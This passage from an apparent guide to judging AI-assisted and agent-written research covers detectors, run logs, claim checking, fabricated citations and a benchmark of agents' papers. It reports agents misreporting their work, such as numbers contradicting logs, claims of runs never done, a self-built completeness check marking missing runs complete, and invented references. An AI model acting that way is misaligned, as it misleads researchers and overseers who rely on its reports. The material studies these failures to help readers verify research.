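| Sensitivity and false-positive rate | Flag is right if 20% of papers are AI-written | Flag is right if 2% are |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 1% (textbook example) | 96% | 66% |
| 40% and 2.2% (*JAMA Network Open* figures) | 82% | 27% |

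Passing a detector doesn't prove that a person wrote the paper, either. With the second set of rates, if 20% of all papers were AI-written, about 13% of the unflagged papers would be too.

These rates do not transfer reliably to other papers. Fourie cites work by Jabarian and Imas showing that a detector's errors depend on its threshold and on the kind of text. False positives may also have become more common since 2022, because people pick up phrases from the AI text they read. He and Bu warn of false positives on formulaic technical prose and on the writing of non-native English speakers. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Policy Does Not Apply to the Person Who Wrote It*, quotes an MIT committee that advised instructors in August 2026 against relying on detectors, partly because students respond with "humanisers", programs that remove the patterns that detectors measure. An author can also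 use a humaniser, or rewrite the text by hand. Before giving weight to a flag, a reader should look for an independent test of that detector on edited text and on non-native writers in the same field.

Detectors can also mislead readers about text that a model has only lightly edited. In *What AI can do for math* (2026), the mathematician Alice Barbora Tumpach discloses using a basic model to correct the grammar because English is not her native language. If a detector flagged a text like this, it might be correct that a model had changed the wording, but a reader could easily conclude that a model had written the piece.

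The right base rate therefore depends on the question. If the question is whether a model wrote or edited any of the text, the base rate is high; Saad and Ting estimate 54% for astronomy. A flag from the textbook detector would then be right about 99% of the time, but readers would learn little from it that they could not have guessed. If the question is whether agents did the research, the base rate may be much lower, and the detector was not built to answer that question.

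### Who wrote the words and who did the research

AI-text detectors examine only a paper's wording, and this is their most important limitation. *FPT iff PTIME*, the paper with the yes/no table, reports substantial AI work on its proofs but none in its writing, so a perfect detector would pass it. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026) reports that AI drafted or substantially revised almost all the prose, so a perfect detector would flag it. Models did essential work on the proofs in both papers, and a reader couldn't tell from either result whether those proofs are right.

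Fourie found the same mismatch on a larger scale. A detector flagged the prose of only about one in seven economics papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed any. The authors who disclosed had mostly used AI on code and data, which doesn't affect the wording of an introduction. Fourie also looked for signs of AI use in the analysis, such as particular statistical corrections that models might suggest, but the most promising one was too rare and noisy to use.

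A dispute at Dartmouth College in autumn 2026 was partly about the difference between using AI for wording and using it for ideas. The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026) reports that the student newspaper ran a detector called Pangram on recent writing by the provost, Santiago Schnell, and said that it rated nine works as almost entirely AI-generated. Schnell replied that he used AI for language, clarity and organisation, but developed the ideas, did the research and prepared the drafts himself. Palfrey (2026), in *Academic Writing and AI*, reports that Schnell resigned in late October, denying the allegations and saying that he had not had an adequate chance to respond. Nine flagged works are stronger evidence about the wording than one, but not nine times as strong, because a habit of style that misleads a detector once may mislead it again. The flags could not establish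 who had the ideas, and earlier drafts, notes and the record of exchanges with the model would have been better evidence of that.

### Prompts, transcripts and signed logs

Such records can show much more than a disclosure or a detector. The simplest kind is a release of the prompts. Gusev and Bernal Neira, whose agents produced 45 potential papers, published the agents' unedited output as it stood on 25 September 2026, along with verbatim examples of their prompts. Readers can see how little scientific direction the agents received. But the examples are only a selection, and publishing output doesn't show that anyone checked it. Gusev and Bernal Neira say they have not checked all of theirs.

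An author's own history of the project is often easier to use. In a closing note, Enomoto credits each main result to the author or a named model and gives dates, including the minute (14:33 on 6 July 2026) when Claude Fable 5 proposed the conjecture that became the paper's subject. Enomoto also reports that several AI reviews missed gaps in two of the proofs, which came to light when GPT-5.6 Sol translated the paper into Lean. An author trying to make the process look good could have left this out, but Enomoto still chose what to include. Liu openly describes the timeline in the Kac's walk paper as a reconstruction, and a reconstruction is weaker evidence than notes made at the time.

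A third option is to treat the use of AI as a research object, a package of files that others can inspect like data or code. Binkyte and colleagues propose that the package contain at least the model and version, its settings, the prompts, the outputs and a record of human edits. They built an example for a literature review, with a one-page card summarising the package. More simply, *Foundations of Algebraic Architecture Theory* (2026) points readers to a file in its code repository that lists the tools, their purposes and the checks.

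Binkyte and colleagues removed the transcripts from their example to protect confidential material and published hashes in their place. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. If the authors later show the transcript to an editor, the editor can compute its hash and confirm that it is the same file. But a matching hash does not show that the transcript was complete or genuine when it was hashed. Somebody could delete unfavorable parts of a transcript, or have a model invent a conversation, before hashing it. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that people could alter logs after the fact. Their card also states that the authors verified every claim, which readers have to take on trust, as with any disclosure.

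A digital signature also shows who vouches for a file. An author's signature on a run log shows only that the author stands by it. The log is harder to fake if the company running the model signs and dates it as each request is made, because the author would need the company's help. But it would miss any attempts the author ran through another account or service. Dates in a code repository are weaker evidence, since the person who saves the files can usually set them.

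Even a complete and genuine log may not show why a claim is in the paper. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that most logs record what an agent did, such as its searches and the code it ran, without linking each claim to its evidence. They describe a case from an earlier system, The AI Scientist, where the plan called for testing several settings. Later revisions of the code effectively tested only one, but the paper still described the full set. Even if the log had recorded every step, a reader would have found the error only by comparing the plan with the code that finally ran.

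## Sorting the claims and deciding what to check first

Even with a complete log, few readers have time to check a whole paper. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) ran a checking program on 99 agent-written papers and found 14,577 numerical claims, about 147 per paper. Readers have to choose which claims to check, and sorting the claims by the evidence each one needs makes that choice easier.

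### Six types of claim

Meng and colleagues based their audit on a standard they call Chain-of-Evidence, which requires a record of where every claim came from. It covers four types of claim. A citation claim needs a real source that matches the paper's description. A numerical claim needs a recorded output, such as a log entry or a measurement, and a methodological claim needs code that does what the paper describes. A conclusion needs supporting claims and sound reasoning from them. The standard leaves out theoretical properties and qualitative observations, which are harder to check automatically. For agent-written papers, it helps to add two more types, theorems, which need a proof, and novelty claims, which need a search of earlier work.

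A paper about the simulated epidemic described earlier might make one claim of each type:

| Claim | Type | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier survey found that a third of all contacts involve children | Citation | The survey, with that finding in it |
| In the simulation, infected people stay at home after two days | Methodological | The code that keeps them at home |
| Closing schools lowered the peak of infections by 23% | Numerical | The output of that run |
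| Cities should close schools early in an epidemic | Conclusion | The claims it depends on, and the reasoning |
| The simulated epidemic always dies out below a certain contact rate | Theorem | A proof |
| No earlier simulation included school buses | Novelty | A search of earlier work |

The conclusion is the best place to start because it shows which other claims matter. Here the conclusion depends on the 23% and on how the simulation works, but not on the school buses. Unstated assumptions belong on the list too. Closing schools would achieve little if the children met elsewhere, so the list needs a seventh claim, that children mostly don't meet elsewhere when schools close. Ma notes that a central claim may appear in slightly different forms in the abstract, results and conclusion. Readers should list the strongest version, since other people are likely to repeat it.

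*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends finalizing the list of claims before checking any of them, so that nobody can quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one. If a claim is ambiguous, both readings go on the list. For example, "the largest value is 0.37" could mean exactly 0.37 or a rounded figure. Eigner and colleagues split an ambiguous claim this way in their own trial, then proved one reading and refuted the other.

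### Which checks are strongest

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks in eight tiers. A check ranks higher if passing it comes closer to guaranteeing that the claim is true, and if it is harder for a system to pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the paper's theorem |
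| 2 | Executable test | Cases outside the test, and right answers from a wrong method |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | Why the result occurred |
| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | Whether the sources are right and support the conclusion |
| 5 | Score from a stand-in measure or a trained model | Whether the score tracks what matters |
| 6 | Human expert's judgment | What the expert missed or took on trust |
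| 7 | Agreement between agents, or a log of their actions | Errors that the agents share |
| 8 | A model's opinion, often of its own work | Almost everything |

The order in the middle is debatable. An epidemiologist who spends a day with the simulation could find an unrealistic assumption that no comparison with cited sources would reveal. Ding and colleagues place experts lower because a system can mislead them, for instance with persuasive prose. The ladder therefore ranks checks by how hard they are to fool, not by how much of the paper they cover. Even a test in the second tier is easy to fool if the agent wrote it.

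The ladder applies to individual claims. In the epidemic paper, rerunning the code could confirm the 23%, but only expert judgment supports the advice to close schools. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim in a paper often lends credibility to the others. Their example is programs that search for equations to fit a set of measurements. Fresh data can show that an equation predicts well, but not that it is a law of nature, because other equations might predict equally well.

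A check can also be sound but address the wrong claim. For example, a statistics package may run a test correctly, but on a different subset of the data from the one used in the paper. Eigner and colleagues suggest stating in a plain sentence what the tool tested, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", and comparing that with the claim. They call a claim "proved" only if it has a general proof or an exact certificate, "checked on examples" if someone has tried it on a few cases, and "numerically supported" if it rests on approximate computation.

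### What research systems release

Readers can use the ladder only if authors release enough material to run the checks. Ding and colleagues examined the papers and public materials for 24 runnable research systems and found that 20 (83%) released code. Only nine (38%) released seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) or execution traces (records of what the system did). Without them, a reader can often study the method but not reproduce the run behind a reported number. Only nine systems reported any check that their ideas were new, and none reported independent evidence that its check worked.

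These figures come from one person's coding of all 24 systems. A second person recoded a random ten, but only from the abstracts, and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released materials and 60% of those for both novelty checks and how authors selected results. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs. The search ended in June 2026, so the rates may already be out of date. We can be fairly confident that authors release code much more often than seeds or traces, but the novelty figure is only a rough guide.

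Ding and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for reviewing papers about research agents. Most of it also works for papers that agents write.

| What to look for | Minimum evidence | Systems that disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Where people intervened | A list of those points | 88% |
| Code | A repository that runs | 83% |
| How the authors chose the result | The number of attempts and the selection rule | 67% |
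| Seeds or execution traces | Enough to repeat the run | 38% |
| Novelty check | The method, with independent checks of a sample | 38% |
| Strength of the baseline | Where it came from and how much tuning it received | Not measured |
| Independent evaluation | An evaluator other than the system that made the claim | Not measured |
| Hypotheses stated in advance | A dated registration | Not measured |

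The percentages count disclosures, many of which may not meet the minimum evidence. For example, a link to a repository is enough only if the repository includes the scripts, data and software environment needed to rerun the result. A usable trace records the prompts, tool calls, model, outputs and seed, so a screenshot or a few selected exchanges are insufficient.

### What a passed check is worth

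A passed check is evidence for a claim only if sound claims pass it more often than unsound ones. Its weight is the ratio of those two chances, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio:

weight of a pass = P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

To update a belief, a reader multiplies the odds before the check by this ratio. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim mean a probability of 75%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled a sample of 211 numerical results from agent-written papers. They could trace 158 to the right experiment in the agent's files, but not the other 53, so the odds that a number in this sample was traceable were about 3 to 1 before any automated check. A strict program, which also tests whether the words around a number fit the entry in the files, passed 78 of the 158 traceable numbers (49%) and 7 of the 53 untraceable ones (13%). Traceable numbers were therefore about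 3.7 times as likely to pass (0.49/0.13). Multiplying 3 by 3.7 gives odds of about 11 to 1, so a number that passes has roughly a 92% chance of being traceable.

A language model given the same task accepted 95% of the traceable numbers and 36% of the untraceable ones. Its approval therefore has a weight of about 2.65 and raises the chance that a number is traceable from 75% to 89%. The most obvious check, whether the number appears anywhere in the agent's files, is almost useless. All the traceable numbers passed it, but so did 50 of the 53 untraceable ones, so passing has a weight of about 1.06 and raises the chance from 75% to 76%. An author's assurance that every number in the paper also appears in the logs is therefore very weak evidence that the numbers are traceable.

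These weights are only illustrative, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately included extra numbers that the strict program had passed. The result also depends on the starting odds. A reader who thinks half the numbers in a paper are untraceable should start at 1 to 1, and a pass from the strict program would then raise the chance that a number is traceable to only 79%. Even a traceable number can come from a badly designed experiment.

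The strict program failed 51% of the traceable numbers and 87% of the untraceable ones, so a failure multiplies the odds of traceability by about 0.58, lowering the chance only from 75% to 64%. That is a reason to look more closely, but not to accuse anyone. Failing the obvious check, which looks for the number anywhere in the files, is stronger evidence. Only three of the 211 numbers failed it, and all three were untraceable.

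### Checks that fail together

Readers can multiply the weights of several passed checks only if the checks are independent. This means that an unsound claim that passes one check is no more likely than other unsound claims to pass the next, and the same holds for sound claims. Checks often aren't independent because they share a source of error.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers. If they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

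*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for language models' written answers, both accept 2.1%. If the better checker makes only mistakes that the other also makes, both accept 5%. If both checkers also accept every true claim, their joint approval has a weight of 200, 47 and 20 in these three cases, respectively. The better checker's approval alone would have a weight of 20, so in the last case the second opinion adds nothing.

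Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

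Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Because their errors overlapped, the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and the task was narrow, so the exact figures may not apply to current models reading papers. But better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

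Readers should therefore ask what could make two checks fail together. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the reviewing agent in a research pipeline often relies on the same evidence as the writing agent, so it can confirm that the paper is consistent but miss an earlier error. Two tools can also misread a claim in the same way. Eigner and colleagues recommend writing each tool's code from the original claim, because translating one tool's code for another would copy any misreading.

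Checks that work in different ways may combine better than similar ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried a strict program and a language model on 129 numbers they had not used for tuning, 35 of which were untraceable. If the two checks missed numbers independently, about two of the 35 would be expected to get past both, and one did. That is too few cases to prove independence, but the result is encouraging.

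### How many claims to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of a paper's claims is bad and a reader checks *k* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one bad claim is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 10% of a paper's claims are bad, checking ten at random gives a 65% chance of finding at least one bad claim, and checking 29 gives a 95% chance. If only 1% are bad, the reader must check 299 claims to have a 95% chance, and most papers contain fewer numbers than that. Sampling can reveal that a paper is careless throughout, but it is a poor way to find a single error.

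If *k* random checks find nothing wrong, the reader can be 95% confident that the share of bad claims is below roughly 3/*k*, or about 10% for 29 checks. This assumes that checking a bad claim always reveals the problem. If it does so only half the time, the reader has to halve *p* in the formula, and 29 checks of a paper with 10% bad claims have only a 77% chance of finding one.

The sample also has to be random, because readers who pick claims by eye tend to choose the prominent ones, which the author is most likely to have checked. The simplest method is to number the claims and pick them with a random number generator. Ten numbers from the same table don't count as ten independent checks, because they may all come from the same run.

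Readers should check each claim that the conclusion depends on, because a random sample of ten from 147 numbers has about a 7% chance of including any particular one. They can use the sample to judge how careful the rest of the paper is.

### Matching the effort to the use

Someone skimming the epidemic paper for ideas can stop after finding the main conclusion and what kind of check supports it. They should then treat the result as something to look into, not as a fact.

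Citing the paper requires more checking, but only of the cited claim and whatever it depends on. Someone who cites the 23% should trace it to the run that produced it and check that the run simulated what the paper describes. The citation's wording should also match the evidence. "In one simulation, closing schools lowered the peak by 23%" is safer than "closing schools lowers the peak by 23%".

A researcher who wants to build on the simulation needs to rerun it, check every claim the new work depends on, and check a sample of the others. Eigner and colleagues also suggest changing one assumption or piece of data at a time and repeating the check. If the researcher removes all contact between pupils at school and closing schools still lowers the peak by 23%, something other than school contacts is producing the result.

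Acting on the paper, as a health department would by closing schools, is the most demanding use of it. The department should look for evidence that doesn't share the paper's weaknesses, such as a different team's model or records from past closures. If closing schools would do nine times as much harm when the conclusion is false as it would do good when the conclusion is true, the odds that it is true should be better than 9 to 1. A pass from the strict program would raise the odds that the 23% is traceable from 3 to 1 to about 11 to 1, which is above that threshold. But those odds cover only traceability, so the department would still have to find out whether children meet elsewhere when schools close.

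## Checking the references

Language models can cite works that do not exist, and these fabricated references can look flawless, with plausible authors, a real journal and page numbers. A reader has to check whether the cited work exists, whether the title, authors and identifier in the entry all belong to it, and whether it supports the paper's claim. This order saves time because the first two checks usually take a minute or two and the last can take an hour.

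### Does the work exist?

The quickest way to check that a cited paper exists is to search for its exact title in a scholarly database. Crossref holds the records that publishers file when they register a DOI, the permanent identifier most journal articles have. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are broad indexes that also cover works without a DOI, and arXiv has its own search. None of them is complete, so a title missing from one may be in another.

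If all four searches fail, a reader can check where the work supposedly appeared. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, did this for a paper cited as appearing at a 2021 computer systems conference, and found no such paper in the complete proceedings. Often a reader can't make this check. A failed search is still only a reason to look further, because indexes miss many real theses, technical reports and workshop papers. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reviewed 326 references that an automatic search had failed to confirm and found that only 13 were fabricated.

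Google Scholar covers more than the other databases, but a listing there doesn't prove that a work exists. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found a listing that attributed a paper to a 2024 language-processing conference, although the conference never published it. Other papers had already cited it. Readers should look for the text itself or the publisher's page.

### Do the title, authors and identifier belong together?

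A real identifier can make a fabricated reference look genuine. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. About a third had a working identifier or link that led to a different paper. For example, "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" was listed with a valid arXiv number that belongs to a paper with a different title and authors. A reader who checks only that the link opens a real paper will miss this kind of fabrication, as will a program that tests only whether identifiers work.

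The remedy is to look up the identifier and compare the title, full author list, venue and year listed there with those in the entry. Some mismatches are subtle. İlter found a reference to the 2023 paper Self-Refine that gave the right arXiv number but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the end of the title. İlter calls such entries chimeric because they combine details from real works into a reference to a work that doesn't exist. Nine of the 13 fabricated references were chimeric, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine.

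But most wrong identifiers are ordinary mistakes. In the same papers, İlter found 41 real works cited with wrong or broken identifiers, about three times the number of fabricated references. Authors also rename preprints, so an entry may match the title of an earlier version. Sakai and colleagues were cautious and counted a reference as fabricated only if they found no similar work, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors.

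Software can run these checks on a whole list. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five programs on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a problem by only about 1.9, while a pass divides them by about 16. The second figure depends on a single missed reference, but it suggests setting aside the references that pass and checking the flagged ones by hand.

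These programs often misread PDFs, which can make real references look fabricated. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers led nowhere. The program had run identifiers together with neighbouring text and mistaken pieces of tables for references. When İlter checked the authors' source files, none of the 939 flagged citations traced back to a fabricated reference. Readers should check the source files too if the authors have released them.

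Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is less reliable than opening its record. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, to judge 100 references, half of them valid. Even with online search, the models were right only 38% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but readers should still ask the chatbot for a link to the record and open it.

### Does the source support the claim?

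The epidemic paper described earlier cites a survey as finding that a third of all contacts involve children. Even if the survey exists and the entry is correct, the survey may have covered only contacts at home, or found that a third of children's contacts are with other children, which is a different claim. To find out, a reader has to locate the relevant passage and compare whom the survey studied, what it measured and how confidently it states the result with the paper's claim. If the figure comes from an earlier work, the reader needs to check that work instead.

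Reading the abstract is often not enough. In Meng and colleagues' pipeline, a language model judges whether each cited work's abstract supports the claim. This can catch an irrelevant source, but it would miss that a study covered only household contacts if that detail appeared only in the methods section.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, believe that real sources cited for claims they don't make are more common than fabricated ones, and harder to detect. They did not measure how common, and a database lookup could not show whether a source supports a claim, because that depends on what both texts mean. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini likewise calls inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations the bigger problem. Reading the most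 important sources is therefore worthwhile even if every entry in the list has passed the easier checks.

### Where fabricated references come from

Xu and colleagues explain that a model writing a reference from memory combines author names, title words and venues that often occur together in a field, and that the result looks right because references have a rigid format. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model.

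Those rates are probably out of date, but the pattern of errors may still help readers decide which references to check first. The share of invalid references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, and the references that models repeated most consistently were to famous papers. References to recent, little-known papers are therefore the most suspicious.

A system that retrieves its sources first can copy the title, authors and identifier from a database record instead of inventing them. Meng and colleagues found no fabricated references among 337 from ScientistOne, which works this way, while the worst of the systems they compared it with fabricated 21% of its references. They were auditing their own system, but anyone with the papers could repeat the check.

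A model can search for a topic and still fill in a reference's details from memory instead of copying them from a record. This may be why switching on online search made no consistent difference in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Retrieval also carries over any errors in the database, including listings for papers that don't exist.

### How common fabricated references are

The 100 NeurIPS references came from a scan by GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. Its program flagged references that it could not find online or in scholarly databases, and its staff checked the flags. Ansari reports that GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found fabricated references in 53, or 1.1%. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

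Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited the references in about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet*. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the papers. The team compared each reference with the record for its identifier, then searched for the title if the two disagreed. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to the widely quoted one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The true share is probably higher. The audit left out more than a fifth of the references because they had no usable identifier and, according to Practical Neurology, did not estimate how many fabrications it missed.

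Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, the biomedical archive that Topaz also used. They measured the share of references whose titles they could not find, then subtracted the share from before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology server bioRxiv to 1.91% on the social science server SSRN. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, but they cannot tell from this method which references are fabricated.

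Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are fabricated, nearly 20 times the rate that Topaz's counts imply even for early 2026. Topaz could find only fabrications that came with an identifier, and Zhao and colleagues may have counted some real works that had become harder to match, so the true rate may lie between the two.

*Nature* reported in April 2026 that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI. That is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' estimate, since most affected papers contain only a few invalid references.

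Several smaller studies checked suspicious references by hand. Sakai and colleagues looked at language-processing conferences, and Xu and colleagues looked at AI and security conferences. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared four conferences in 2021 and 2025 and found suspicious references in all four 2025 proceedings.

| Study | Papers examined | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|
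| Columbia Nursing | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% |
| Ansari | 4,841 papers at NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | 14,607 AI and security papers, 2025 | 1.6%, including real works with badly wrong details |
| Sakai and colleagues | 10,606 language-processing papers, 2025 | 2.6% |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | Four conferences, 2025 | Up to 6% |
| İlter | 50 surveys about language models, 2025–26 | 8% |

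İlter's 8% looks high because survey papers have long reference lists, averaging about 186 entries here. Only 0.14% of the references were fabricated, and two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 fabricated references in the 2026 proceedings of a computing education conference, up from three in 2025. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers. Most of these studies cover papers by people who may have used AI, so their rates don't apply to agent-written papers, where the rate depends largely on whether the system retrieves its sources.

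### Checking a sample

Suppose a paper has 40 references, 8 of them fabricated, and a reader checks 10 at random. The chance that all 10 are genuine is

(32/40) × (31/39) × … × (23/31) ≈ 0.08

so the reader has about a 92% chance of finding at least one fabricated reference. The simpler formula in the previous section would give 89%. The chance is slightly higher here because the list is short and the reader never checks the same entry twice.

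Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers in the audit had only one or two fabricated references. If 2 of a paper's 40 references are fabricated, checking 10 gives a 44% chance of finding at least one. If only one is fabricated, the chance falls to 25%, and a reader would have to check 38 for a 95% chance of finding it. Anyone planning to build on the paper may as well check them all.

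### Whether one fabricated reference discredits the paper

A fabricated reference shows that nobody checked that entry against its source. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, goes much further, arguing in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that if authors clearly did not check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". arXiv now bans such authors for a year. There is some evidence that papers with fabricated references tend to have other problems too. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, even though they do not systematically check references.

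But careful researchers also copy reference entries without checking them, and 41.5% of the 94 researchers in Xu and colleagues' survey admitted to doing so. They can pick up a fabricated reference from Google Scholar without using a language model. Sakai and colleagues therefore oppose automatic penalties. A reader may also mistake a real reference for a fabricated one if no index lists the work.

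How much a fabricated reference undermines the rest of the paper depends partly on what it was cited for. If the epidemic simulation took its contact rates from a survey that doesn't exist, its 23% result has no basis, even if the code runs correctly. If the missing work was one of five cited for the remark that epidemics are costly, the simulation is unaffected. The number of fabrications matters too. One could be a slip, but Topaz's audit included a paper in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated, and its author almost certainly didn't look at the list.

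How much a fabricated reference matters also depends on how much else the reader has to take on trust. A theorem with a computer-checked proof still holds if the paper's introduction cites a source that doesn't exist. A fabricated reference is more serious in the river survey described earlier, because readers have only the author's word for the measurements, and the fabrication shows that the author was careless. After confirming one fabrication, a reader should check the whole list and stop relying on the author's assurances about anything else.

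Publication in a journal is little reassurance that a paper's references are real. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references, and estimate that 85% of the fabricated references remained.

A reference list with no fabricated entries is only weak evidence that a paper is sound, because most unsound papers have such lists too. Suppose 99% of sound papers and 90% of unsound ones contain no fabricated references. Finding none would then raise a reader's confidence that a paper is sound from 75% to only about 77%. Systems that retrieve their sources can avoid fabricated references regardless of the quality of the research. ScientistOne's 15 papers had no fabricated references, but one of them described a method that did not match its code.

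## Tracing the reported numbers to the work behind them

Agents' papers often contradict the agents' own code and logs. To measure how often, Lee, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark of 15 open problems in *Into the Unknown* (October 2026). Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The problems span fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and need only a computer. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, 135 in total, with no time limit.

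The scientists also decided what a good follow-up would have to achieve, and the agents received these requirements with the task. A paper had to meet three conditions:

- Integrity: the paper describes the work truthfully. Its numbers match the logs, for example, and its method matches the code.
- Completeness: the agent supplies everything the task asks for, such as a log for every run and a plan dated before the experiments.
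- Sufficiency: the results meet the standard the scientist set for that problem.

No paper met all three conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed on integrity, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers did. In 90 of the 114 failures the paper didn't match its code, in 85 its numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 it reported work the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one problem.

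These results sound worse than they are, because a paper failed the integrity condition if it failed any one of its roughly 18 items. An agent that got 95% of items right, with its mistakes scattered at random, would pass all 18 only about 40% of the time (0.95¹⁸). Some of the mistakes were also small, such as claiming ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine. Lee and colleagues also counted the papers that passed at least 90% of the items. By that count, GPT-6 Astra rose to 13 papers and the other two to 9 each, so the strict rule explains some of the failures. The remaining six agents still had no passing papers, so it doesn't explain their results.

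The agents' own checks were a poor safeguard. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four versions of a method at two settings, but its launch script left out one setting. It then built a completeness check from the same script, so the check marked all 41 runs as complete although four planned runs had never started.

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and items. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, and GPT-6 Astra passed 6. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, so GPT-6 Astra's lead is probably not just a result of favouring its own work. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient overall and especially towards Anthropic's agents, though the extra leniency towards Anthropic's agents could be chance. The ranking of the companies' agents is more reliable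 than the pass rates, because nobody has established which judge is closer to a human expert on integrity.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Most unsupported numbers in the benchmark papers seem to be misattributed rather than invented, meaning that they are real values reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 were settings, such as an error tolerance, or mistakes in extracting the numbers. The other 211 are the results described earlier, including 53 unsupported numbers, which they couldn't trace to the right experiment. Only six of the 53 were missing from the agent's files, and the other 47 were misattributed. After correcting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers in these papers are misattributed.

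The mistakes followed a few patterns:

| What the paper reported | Where the value came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation in a different experiment |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline it was supposed to beat |
| An average over three seeds | A single seed |
| An error of 0.144 for a control | A different version of the method |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 | A timer that read 1.57 seconds |
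| A result of 0.1000 | A setting in a configuration file |

Even the six missing numbers may not have been made up. Some came from earlier papers, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

The labels are fairly reliable, but they are not independent because both labellers belonged to the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules. That person also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels and changed five of them, each time to "misattributed", so the study may, if anything, have counted too many numbers as traceable.

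A misattributed number can do as much damage as an invented one. If a paper reports the baseline's score as the new method's, the comparison between them is meaningless. Checking whether a number exists in the files can expose an invented number but will miss a misattributed one. Between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, did appear in the files.

### Why searching for a number isn't enough

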